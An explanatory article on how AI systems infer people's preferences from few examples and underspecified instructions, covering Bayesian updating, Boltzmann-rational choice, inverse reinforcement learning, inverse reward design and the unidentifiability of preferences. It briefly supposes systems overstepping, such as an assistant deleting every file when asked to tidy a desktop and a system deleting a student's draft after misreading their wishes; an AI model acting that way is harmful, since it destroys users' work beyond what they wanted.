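# Inferring human preferences from few examples and vague instructions: the methods and the case for stating the preference explicitly

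## What does it mean to infer what someone wants from a few examples or a vague instruction?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from incomplete evidence, such as a short request, a few things they did earlier, or a handful of choices between options. A preference is what the person would favour among the available options, whether or not they have said so. The task comes up wherever a machine acts on somebody's behalf. It has become more pressing with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out instructions. Anyone can now instruct these systems in ordinary words, which leave a great deal out.

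An underspecified instruction is one that several different actions would satisfy, although the person wants only some of them. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "prepare an apple" to introduce a set of test tasks for simulated household agents. An agent that receives this request must decide whether to wash the apple, whether to cut it, and where to put it. Any combination would count as preparing an apple, but someone who wanted clean slices on a plate will be annoyed to find a whole, unwashed apple on the counter.

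### Why people leave things out

The standard explanation comes from the philosophy of language. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated talk as a cooperative effort in which each party contributes what the shared purpose requires at that moment. His maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, and another maxim is to be brief. His analogy was a person mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. On this account, someone who says "prepare an apple" leaves out the washing because they expect the listener to supply it.

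Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much, since extra information might only waste time. But he also noted that hearers may look for a special reason for it. If you tell a housemate of ten years to prepare an apple "and wash it first", they may wonder what is wrong with this apple. So spelling everything out can mislead the hearer, even if the speaker has the patience to do it.

Leaving things out works only if the listener can fill them in, as the housemate can but a newly delivered robot can't. People also leave things out without meaning to. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has a category for standards that a user might not mention even when asked about their goals, such as wanting a coding assistant to keep to the programming language already in use. People who write instructions for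 a living miss things too. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a developer building a travel adviser may not think of visa reminders, because the need arises only on international trips.

Xu and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences as they choose. If that is right, there is sometimes no fully formed preference to infer, and an assistant can at best predict what the person would settle on once they faced the options.

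### Defaults and their limits

An assistant can fill in what it hasn't been told with a default, meaning whatever most people would want, or with evidence about the particular person. Defaults settle many cases, but not those where several answers are equally sensible. Xu and colleagues point out that some households keep eggs in the fridge and some in the pantry. The assistant can't work out from common sense which kind of household it is in.

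To test models' defaults, Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements across three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). They left some of the requirements out of each prompt and checked whether three models from 2024 and early 2025 met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather.

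Stronger models guessed more in that experiment, so current ones would probably do better. The finding about stability seems more likely to last. Success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as success on stated ones. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o from the May 2024 version to the August version, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim unless the prompt asked for it. Because defaults are a property of the model, they can change even when the user's wishes haven't.

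A wrong default can also do damage. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should act, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI advises considering which actions depend heavily on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking where appropriate. Anthropic wants requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may well want several, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. These aims are sensible, but the assistant still needs evidence of what the particular person wants.

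### What counts as evidence

The instruction is evidence of what the person wants, because they chose its words. Other evidence includes demonstrations, in which the person does the task themselves, such as an email they wrote; comparisons, in which they choose one of two options; and edits they make to the system's draft. Sometimes the system can also ask them a question and use the answer.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that nearly all of these can be interpreted as choices from a set of options, where the person tends to choose what serves them better. To interpret a choice, a system needs to know what the options were and what each would have meant for its own behaviour. In a comparison, the options are the two items shown. In a demonstration, they are all the ways the person could have done the task. When somebody switches a robot off,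 the alternative was to leave it running, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. A row of shoes by the door is also evidence of a preference, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

The weak point is that the system usually has to guess which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, if someone ate an apple whole because every knife was in the dishwasher, a system that assumed they could have sliced it might wrongly infer that they prefer whole apples.

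Some kinds of evidence also rule out more possible preferences than others. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room, where the person may care about keeping off a rug, keeping the rug clean, and reaching a goal. Suppose the person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug. That choice rules out the half of the possible preferences that favor walking over the rug, but it doesn't show how much the goal matters. A demonstration of the same path rules out more, because the person also chose it over all the paths that don't reach the goal.

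Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, observe that the assistant's draft influences the person's final version and that people leave an adequate draft alone, so a system that learns only from edits can't tell a good draft from an excellent one. A system can ask directly about what it doesn't know, but answering takes the person's attention, which the short request was meant to save.

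### Why a few examples are not enough

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that one person's interactions with a system are often too few to learn from, which is why many methods pool data from people who seem alike.

A few examples can fit many different rules. Suppose a robot has watched someone wash an apple, a pear and a bunch of grapes. The three episodes have five things in common: the food was fruit, the person ate it raw, they ate it with the skin on, they were at home, and it was lunchtime. Their rule might be to wash food whenever some combination of these conditions holds. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the empty one, which means always washing food. All 32 rules fit the three episodes, but they differ on whether the person would wash a carrot, or wash fruit at a picnic or at dinner.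 If the robot then sees the person eat an unwashed banana at home for lunch, it can rule out every rule that doesn't mention the skin, which leaves 16.

Even that halving assumes that the person never makes a mistake, and they may have forgotten the banana. Researchers therefore often model people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so, and a parameter sets how reliably they do. An episode that conflicts with a rule then makes the rule less likely without eliminating it. Researchers call a preference identifiable when enough evidence of a given kind would single it out. The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount, because no number of lunches at home would let the robot distinguish a rule about lunch from a rule about all meals.

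In real behaviour, each example also shows several habits at once. The person who washes the apple may wipe the counter first and put the knife away afterwards. Xu and colleagues therefore use the new request in the inference, because "prepare an apple" calls for the habit of washing it and "tidy the kitchen" calls for the habit of putting the knife away. A system that summarised the person before seeing the request might record the wrong habit.

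### Two routes from examples to behaviour

A system that has some examples can use them in two ways.

- Implicit learning: examples → behaviour
- Explicit inference: examples → written statement of the preference → behaviour

In implicit learning, the system adapts its behaviour to the examples without producing a readable statement of what it has learned. In explicit inference, it first produces a preference description, a readable statement of the inferred preference such as "this person washes fruit before eating it", and then acts on that description. A system that reasons about the preference internally and outputs only the plan falls somewhere in between.

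In symbols, let *D* be the demonstrations, *I* the instruction, *E* the current surroundings, *A* an action and *S* a preference. The implicit route goes directly to the action with the highest *P*(*A* | *D*, *I*, *E*). The explicit route, as Xu and colleagues formalise it, has two steps:

1. Find the preference *Ŝ* with the highest *P*(*S* | *D*, *I*, *E*).
2. Find the action with the highest *P*(*A* | *I*, *Ŝ*, *E*).

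Step 2 does not use the demonstrations, so the planner has no access to anything the description leaves out, including any doubt about whether the description is right. Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance to a preference on which the person wants the apple sliced, and 30% each to two different preferences on which they want it whole. The explicit method picks the most likely preference and slices the apple. Weighing all three preferences would favour leaving it whole, at 60%. A description that recorded the alternatives would avoid this mistake, but it would be longer and harder to act on.

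A description of a preference written from examples cannot add any information about the person beyond what the examples contain, and a model can use the same background knowledge with or without the description. An ideal reasoner would therefore gain nothing from writing the preference down. Any gain must come from the limits of real models, which may pick up irrelevant details, such as the room, the lighting or the particular apple, when they learn directly from recordings. Xu and colleagues argue that putting a preference into words keeps the intention and drops those details, but only experiments can show whether it does.

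### What a system may try to infer

The simplest target is one person's taste in apples or emails. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) lists others that researchers have tried to infer, including group norms, constitutions, the profiles of fictional characters, and people's values. A group norm is a rule that members of a group follow in practice, written down or not, and a constitution here is a list of written principles used to judge or guide a model's answers. When the result is a short text on a person's background, character and preferences, it is called a persona. These targets vary widely in how far they go beyond the evidence. Unlike a rule about washing fruit, a claim about someone's character has implications for almost everything they do.

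### The techniques

A few techniques recur in this subject. In-context learning adapts a model by placing examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training. A reward model is a separate model that learns, usually from comparisons between outputs, to score outputs by how much people would prefer them; developers then train the main model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on the comparisons without a reward model, making each preferred answer more likely and each rejected one less likely relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers train it on the results.

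Methods that infer preferences often pool different users' preferences as a side effect. If one reward model learns from everybody, it scores a response the same way for a user who likes formal prose, one who likes casual prose and one who wants technical detail, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) illustrates.

Most of these techniques can be used with either approach. A prompt can hold raw examples or a description drawn from them, and Tang and colleagues added inferred personas to the start of the prompts for a model they then trained with DPO. Constitutional AI starts from written principles, though in its original form people wrote them and the system inferred nothing.

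### When is it worth writing the preference down?

Written preferences are useful in large part because people can read, dispute and change them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues complain that fine-tuning and reward-based training do not capture preferences in a form that users can interpret or interact with, and that in-context learning from raw examples gives users little control. In a post from the time of the first Claude models, Anthropic claimed a similar advantage for constitutional AI, saying that people could easily specify, inspect and understand the principles the system follows.

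There are also reasons for doubt. Longer instructions are harder to follow, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues performance could drop by 19% as the prompt stated more requirements. Some preferences may be impossible to put into words. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) studies experts who score work subjectively, and suggests that their own stated criteria and reasons may not fully capture how they score. If people can't describe their own judgement, it is hard for a model to infer it from three examples.

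Inspection also helps only if the description is faithful, meaning that the system's behaviour depends on it in the way the text describes. If the file reads "washes fruit" but the robot copies whatever it saw last week, correcting the file changes nothing. A description could improve behaviour without being faithful, or be faithful but wrong about the person. So deciding when a preference is worth writing down means asking separately whether the system then serves the person better and whether people can rely on what they read.

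## How is a preference calculated from a few choices?

When several preferences fit the same evidence, a system can give each of them a probability and revise those probabilities as the person makes more choices. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

*P*(*S* | *c*) = *P*(*c* | *S*) × *P*(*S*) ÷ *P*(*c*)

Here *S* is a possible preference and *c* is a choice the person has made. *P*(*S*) is the prior, the probability of that preference before the system saw the choice, and *P*(*S* | *c*) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. *P*(*c* | *S*) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that preference would make that choice. *P*(*c*) is the sum of the likelihood times the prior over every preference under consideration. Dividing by *P*(*c*) makes the posteriors sum to 1.

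### How likely is a choice?

The likelihood has to come from a model of how people choose. The Boltzmann-rational model, which treats people as mostly but not perfectly reliable, gives this formula:

*P*(*c* | *S*) = exp(β × *U*(*c*, *S*)) ÷ Σ exp(β × *U*(*x*, *S*))

*U*(*x*, *S*) is a utility, a number for how good option *x* is for someone with preference *S*. The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one and grows quickly, so better options get a much larger share of the probability. The symbol Σ means a sum over every option *x* the person could have chosen, including *c*. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, they pick at random, and we can't learn anything about their preference from their choices. If β is very large, they almost always take the best option, so a single choice rules out every preference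 under which another option was better.

Jeon and colleagues argue for this formula over other curves by supposing we know only that people, on average, get within some margin of the best available option. Many patterns of choice would fit that description. Of these, the Boltzmann pattern has the maximum entropy, which means that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the margin. A wider margin gives a lower β. This is a sensible way to choose a formula when we know little, but it isn't evidence that people actually choose this way, and their mistakes are often more systematic.

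With only two options, *a* and *b*, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(β × *U*(*a*, *S*)) gives:

*P*(*a* over *b* | *S*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × [*U*(*a*, *S*) − *U*(*b*, *S*)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from paired comparisons. Developers use it to train reward models for language models, adjusting the parameters to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference in utility multiplied by β, so a careful reader with a mild taste for short summaries and a careless reader with a strong one can produce the same pattern of choices.

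### Three summaries, then a fourth

Suppose a reader chooses between two summaries of an article three times and picks the shorter one every time. The shorter summary always has bullet points, and the longer one never does. The system starts with three hypotheses, "likes short", "likes bullets" and "indifferent", each with a probability of 1/3. For someone who likes short summaries, the shorter one is worth 1 more than the other. For someone who likes bullets, the bulleted one is worth 1 more. An indifferent reader values both equally. Let β be 2.

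A reader who likes short summaries would make each of these choices with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, and so would a reader who likes bullets. An indifferent reader would make each with probability 0.5. If the choices are independent given the preference, we can multiply their probabilities. The likelihood of all three choices is then about 0.683 for "likes short", the same for "likes bullets", and 0.125 for "indifferent". The priors are equal, so they cancel, and dividing each likelihood by the total of about 1.49 gives posteriors of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08.

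Now the reader makes a fourth choice, picking a short summary without bullets over a long one with bullets. The probability of this choice is 0.88 for someone who likes short summaries and 0.12 for someone who likes bullets.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of each of the first three choices | After three choices | Chance of the fourth choice | After four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes short | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
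| Likes bullets | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Indifferent | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The fourth choice separated "likes short" from "likes bullets", which more choices like the earlier ones could not have done. Ten more choices between a short bulleted summary and a long plain one would have nearly ruled out indifference, but would have left the two preferences tied at a probability of just under 0.5 each. Which examples a system has can matter more than how many it has, so an assistant that could pick the next pair to show would do well to pick one that separates the two features.

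These figures depend on β. If β is 0.5, meaning a much less reliable reader, the same four choices leave "likes short" at only 0.49, with 0.30 for "likes bullets" and 0.21 for "indifferent". The figures also depend on the list of hypotheses, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses included. A fourth hypothesis could be that the reader likes both features equally, with each worth 1. With β back at 2 and equal priors of 1/4, adding it lowers "likes short" to 0.49 and gives "likes both" 0.39, so the same four choices no longer clearly favor one hypothesis.

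### From one choice to a sequence of actions

Much of what people do, such as cooking dinner or driving to work, is a series of steps rather than a single choice between two finished items, and each step changes what they can do next. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer from such behaviour a reward function, which gives a number for how good each situation is. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs a model of the surroundings, because the system has to know where each action would have led.

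Ng and Russell worked out all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be the best possible. They then proposed rules of thumb for choosing one, favouring the function that most sharply separates what the person did from worse alternatives.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead kept a probability for every reward function. They applied the Boltzmann model to each step:

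*P*(*a* | *s*, *R*) ∝ exp(α × *Q*\*(*s*, *a*, *R*))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action and *R* is a possible reward function. The parameter α plays the same role as β. *Q*\* is the total reward the person could expect from taking action *a* now and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. It has to include later rewards because someone who walks away from the fruit bowl may be fetching a knife to cut the fruit, and a system that scored only the immediate step would infer that they dislike fruit.

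The method multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, multiplies the result by the prior for *R*, and rescales, as with the summaries. The prior can include background knowledge. For example, in many tasks most situations are worth roughly nothing and a few are worth a lot, so a prior can favour reward functions of that shape. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of theirs. When the person behaves perfectly and the system knows everything they would do, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under one such prior.

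They argued against relying on that single answer because the posterior often has several separate peaks. They proved that a system loses least on average when it plans with the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The same reasoning supported leaving the apple whole.

This takes a lot of computing, since every candidate reward function requires solving a new planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's program moves through the space of reward functions in small steps and reuses its last plan, which usually needs only minor changes. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, their method recovered rewards and behaviour substantially better than Ng and Russell's. One simulated agent had stopped learning early, and the other could look only a limited number of steps ahead. The Boltzmann formula doesn't describe either flaw exactly, which makes the result more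 persuasive, though the experiments involved no people. The method also assumes that the agent isn't exploring and doesn't change its habits over time, but someone learning to cook tries new things and changes their habits.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues treated a whole sequence of actions as one choice. In the simplest form of their model, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(*w* · *f*), where *f* lists the route's features, such as miles of motorway or number of turns, and *w* lists how much the driver cares about each. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same researchers learned route preferences from more than 25 taxi drivers over 100,000 miles of driving. They used these preferences to predict a driver's next turn, route to a known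 destination, and destination from a partly completed route. Prediction is a useful test of such a model, but good predictions don't prove that it has found the driver's real reasons.

### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so all behaviour earns the same reward and whatever the person did was optimal.

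Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged. So does adding a bonus when the person enters a room and always subtracting it, adjusted for any discounting, when they leave. A system that can't distinguish these reward functions from the true one will still act correctly.

Ramachandran and Amir describe an agent that keeps returning to one situation. From there, its usual action leads back to the same situation 40% of the time and to two other situations 30% of the time each. Three explanations fit this behavior: the agent may value the situation it returns to, or it may return only for the chance of reaching one or the other of the remaining two. If someone opens a direct path to one of those two, whether the agent should take it depends on which explanation is correct.

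Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward can be impossible to identify even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. For a class of problems in which behaviour keeps some randomness, they show that it can be identified by observing someone pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. Like the fourth summary, a different environment separates things that had always gone together.

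The randomness can also help measure how strong a preference is. A perfectly reliable reader who prefers shorter summaries picks the shorter one every time, however much they care about length. A reader who follows the Boltzmann model picks the longer one more often when they care less. Over many choices, the rate at which they do this shows how large the difference in value between the options is, relative to β.

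### An instruction as evidence

The same calculation applies to the words of an instruction. Jeon and colleagues use the example "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey by standing still forever, but someone who wanted that would probably have said so. The robot should therefore infer that they want something else done on dry land. This is a Bayesian form of Grice's point about cooperative conversation, that the listener considers what the speaker might have said instead.

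*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a precise kind of instruction, a reward function that an engineer writes for a robot. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, and writes a reward function for those. The robot later encounters lava, which the function doesn't account for. If the robot follows the function literally, it may drive straight in.

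Inverse reward design is a four-step method that treats the reward function an engineer writes as evidence of what she wants, given the conditions she had in mind.

1. Work out how the robot would behave if it followed the written function in the environment the engineer expected.
2. For each reward function she might really have intended, calculate how good that behaviour would be.
3. Use Bayes' rule to give more probability to intended functions on which the behaviour is good, compared with what she could have got by writing something else.
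4. In the new environment, choose a plan that takes account of the remaining uncertainty.

The first three steps amount to this formula:

*P*(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(β × *w* · *f*) ÷ *Z*(*w*)

*w* is the list of weights the engineer may have intended, *v* is the list she wrote, and *M* is the environment she expected. *f* is the average amount of each feature the robot would encounter if it followed *v* in *M*. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential term over every reward function she could have written, and β represents how good she is at writing them.

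Suppose following her function takes the robot over ten squares of dirt, two of grass and none of lava. The behaviour then scores 10 times the dirt weight, plus 2 times the grass weight, plus 0 times the lava weight. The lava weight has no effect on this score, or on the score for any other function she might have written, because the expected environment had no lava. So the robot learns something about grass and dirt, but rightly remains as uncertain about lava as it was under the prior.

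Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a quicker approximation that links the method to inverse reinforcement learning. The robot treats the behaviour from step 1 as if the engineer had demonstrated it, and infers her reward from those demonstrations. β sets how many demonstrations the robot assumes, with greater trust in the engineer corresponding to more demonstrations.

The robot's plan still has to account for uncertainty about the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem supports planning with the average reward function, provided the prior is right. A prior that treats lava as equally likely to be good or bad is a poor guide, because it gives lava an average weight of zero and the robot will cross it whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible reward functions and looked for the path that did best under the harshest of them.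 Some of the sampled functions penalised lava heavily, so the robot went round it.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small simulated maps. In the harder tests, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written function literally, even when the engineer had given them no way to recognise lava as a separate kind of ground. This advantage was harder to achieve when the robot first had to label each square as one of the known kinds of ground, because it could mistake lava for the target. In another test, the robots had two sensors that had always agreed in training but disagreed about the new squares. The robot that took its function literally relied on the sensor that function used, while the robot that used inverse reward design went to a target that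 both sensors recognised.

No engineer took part in the tests. The program picked the written reward function at random in the simpler tests, and the researchers set it themselves in the harder ones. The tests therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions roughly hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the designer's errors are simple and unsystematic. They also point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. They expected follow-up questions to remedy this. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues put such questions to the designer, asking for comparisons of several reward functions, and reported substantially better results in new environments.

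The same reasoning applies to instructions in ordinary words. Someone who tells an assistant to keep summaries under 100 words may be thinking of news articles. If the next document is a medicine leaflet, the instruction is weak evidence about whether they would accept a summary that omits the warnings to stay under the limit, because that question didn't arise with news articles.

### Where the prior and the hypotheses come from

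In all these methods, people decide in advance which features matter and how probable each preference is. That works for grass and dirt, but nobody can list everything a reader might want from a summary.

A language model can suggest hypotheses that nobody programmed, because its training text contains many people's explanations of what they like. Given the three summaries, it might suggest that the reader is on a phone or wants the conclusion first. It can also treat some hypotheses as more plausible than others. For example, it would need much more evidence to infer that a reader prefers an even number of sentences than to infer a preference for short summaries, which is common.

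Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes a related use of Bayes' rule. He argues that one can view aligning a language model as starting from a prior, which is the model after its initial training on large amounts of text, and then conditioning it on evidence about what people prefer. A standard training method rewards good answers while penalising the model for drifting away from its starting point. The ideal result of that training gives each answer a probability proportional to:

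(its probability under the starting model) × exp(reward, divided by the strength of the penalty)

This has the same form as a prior multiplied by a likelihood, but the prior covers possible answers rather than possible preferences. A model can be good at producing the sort of answer people usually like without calculating what this particular reader wants. Korbak also points out that internet text contains falsehoods and abuse, so a prior learned from it includes much that people would not want.

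A strong prior can mislead even when it is reasonable. Suppose a model starts with 0.8 for "likes short", 0.1 for "likes bullets" and 0.1 for "indifferent". After the three original choices, "likes short" rises to 0.87. Its eight-to-one lead over "likes bullets" comes entirely from the prior, because the two features always went together in those choices. If the reader actually likes bullets, they would have to choose a long bulleted summary over a short plain one twice before that hypothesis moved ahead. If the system wrote down "this reader prefers short summaries" after only the three original choices, the sentence would look like a finding about this reader but would mostly be an assumption about readers in general.

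### Learning rewards from demonstrations alone

Comparisons take extra work for people to provide. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a reward model could learn from good example answers instead. The usual way to learn from examples is to train the language model to reproduce them. One weakness of this method is that small errors can build up, because after a mistake the model must continue text unlike any in the examples, and it hasn't been trained to recover.

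Their method adapts inverse reinforcement learning. After some initial training on the examples, it repeats two steps:

1. Let the model write its own answer to each request, then train a reward model to score the example above the model's answer, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Train the language model to earn higher scores from that reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

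Nobody looked at the two answers in each step 1 comparison and chose between them. The method assumes that the example is better. This is reasonable while the model is clearly worse than the examples, but once the model writes some answers that are just as good, the labels for those pairs are wrong.

In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, and a GPT-4 model judged its summaries against those of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's win rate was 24% after ordinary training on examples and 33% with the new method. The method itself used no human comparisons, but human judgements had already shaped the 10,000 example summaries, because the larger model wrote them and had been trained using human comparisons.

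A second experiment used conversations and a 7-billion-parameter model. On a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8% after two rounds, and accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 37.3% to 79.6%. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the example conversations may have lacked the contrasts that would teach a reward model about safety, much as the first three summaries couldn't separate a preference about length from one about bullets.

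These models are small by current standards, and the method learns a single reward from everyone's examples combined. The reward is also hard to inspect, so it took a set of test questions about safety to find out that it had gone wrong there.

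## What goes wrong when the system misunderstands how people choose?

The Boltzmann model allows only for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long their work will take, a bias called the planning fallacy. A system that doesn't account for this has to explain the student's late nights some other way. If it assumes that the student cares too much about short-term rewards, it may infer that they enjoy writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

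Without further assumptions, a system can't infer both a person's preference and the mistakes they tend to make by watching them, however long it watches.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in two parts. The reward function, *R*, is what the person wants. The planner, *p*, turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then a planner and a reward function explain the person when:

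*p*(*R*) = π

Suppose a man plays chess with his daughter every Sunday and always loses. At least three explanations fit.

| What he wants | How he picks his moves |
|---|---|
| To win | He misjudges positions and picks losing moves |
| To lose | He judges positions well and picks losing moves |
| Nothing in particular | He plays from habit, and his habits lose |

All three explanations predict the same moves, so watching another hundred games wouldn't show which is true. But someone who wants to do him a favour needs to know. Chess lessons would please him if he wants to win, but might spoil his Sundays if he is letting his daughter win.

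If we watched him beat his neighbour, most of us would conclude that he loses to his daughter on purpose. That assumes he is equally skilled in both games. He might instead want to win both, but have poor judgement whenever he plays his daughter. That explanation seems far-fetched, but it also fits everything we have seen.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such an explanation always exists, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof picks a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Explanations that predict the same behaviour therefore keep the relative probabilities the prior gave them, as "likes short" and "likes bullets" did after three choices. Unlike in that example, where the right new choice could separate the two, nothing the person does can separate these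 explanations.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

1. Running any correct planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
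2. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner is just a list of what they do. In another, the person gets a point for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the point.
3. So these absurd explanations are among the simplest available.

A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has an opposite that is about equally simple. The opposite explanation reverses everything the person wants, then has the planner reverse it back before choosing an action. It predicts the same behaviour and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Occam's razor therefore gives a system almost no reason to prefer the true reward function to one that ranks the worst outcomes highest.

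Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation would have to record how biased the person is in each kind of situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem of the reversed preference doesn't depend on this conjecture. Both claims assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest program.

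People work out each other's goals all the time and often agree about them, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. We assume, for instance, that fathers sometimes let their children win. Asking the father still requires such assumptions, because his answer is also behaviour, and we have to assume he is sincere.

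Looking inside the person could help in principle. In the paper's example, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may have calculated that her hand is probably better and want his money. Or she may have calculated from his confidence that he will win, and want him to win because she hopes to seduce him. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which calculation she used, but only if the labels in the code meant what they appeared to mean.

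### Assuming the biases, or learning them

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to build what psychologists know about human error into the system's model of people. A known bias can make a choice more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case where a sensible person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer which one they prefer.

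*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to language models playing games. It estimates a model's preferences along with its tendency to look only one step ahead, discount the future, repeat its last action or choose at random. This covers more kinds of error than the Boltzmann formula does, but the researchers still had to choose which ones to include. Other kinds of error could still distort the estimate of the model's preferences.

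The alternative is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents moving around small maps, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. They used six kinds of agent, each with and without random errors. One planned perfectly, one couldn't see far ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. The other two overvalued immediate rewards. One of these failed to foresee that it would give in to temptation, and the other took a long detour to avoid the temptation.

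The researchers compared four ways of interpreting these agents. One assumed the agent was perfect, and another assumed it was Boltzmann-rational. The third learned the planner from 7,000 examples in which the agent's goal was known, then used it to infer the goal in 1,000 new ones. The fourth, which had no examples with known goals, started from a planner trained to imitate a perfect agent, then adjusted the planner and the inferred goals together to fit what the agents did.

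All four used a neural network as the planner, and neural networks plan only approximately. For comparison, Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning calculation that assumed the agent was close to perfect. The score was the reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the most it could have collected. Averaging their results by type of agent gives these figures:

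| Method | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational agent | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the biases, some goals known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the biases, no goals known | 84–87% | 86% | 85–86% |
| Exact planning, near-perfect agent assumed | 96% | 48% | 72% |

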